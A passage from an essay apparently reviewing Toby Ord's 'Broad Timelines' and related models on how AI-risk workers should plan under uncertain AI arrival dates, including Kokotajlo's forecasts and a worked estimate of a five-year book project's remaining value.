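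This usefully corrects Cotton-Barratt's comparison, which treats a success as equally valuable whenever it comes. The numbers are weak, though. Forethought's researchers call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that estimating on a different day could have changed the order. One product also looks wrong, since the first researcher's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.

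### Planning without a date

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people shouldn't choose a date. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and many are uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, who is known for expecting AI soon, gives a 28% chance that it arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo thinks probably won't happen.

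Ord also thinks that waiting for the uncertainty to clear won't work, because he expects it to last until the changes are already happening, when only hasty and blunt responses will be possible. This is a change of emphasis from his 2014 essay, which gave the hope of seeing the problem more clearly as the main reason to delay. He now also says that AI safety is more neglected than it will be later, and that this makes direct work today more valuable. As in Cotton-Barratt's models, neglect raises the value of early work mainly because AI might arrive before more researchers join the field.

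Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to hedge against AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may do too much. They might be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a field or training students. If AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the technology and the politics may all have changed by then. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. He therefore recommends less enthusiasm for work that depends on the details of today's systems. This is the nearsightedness argument again, but he now uses it to favour long projects over quick ones.

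His main example is a book that would take about five years to be written, be published and have an effect. He estimates about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

The 80% figure is a little high, because a book influences people for years and an arrival in year 6 would cut that influence short. If its influence is spread evenly over years 6 to 15, and the yearly chance of arrival stays the same, the book keeps about 65% of its value. That is still a modest loss for a good project. On Kokotajlo's forecast, however, AI is more likely than not to arrive before the book has any effect, so a writer who shares his view should probably choose a quicker project.
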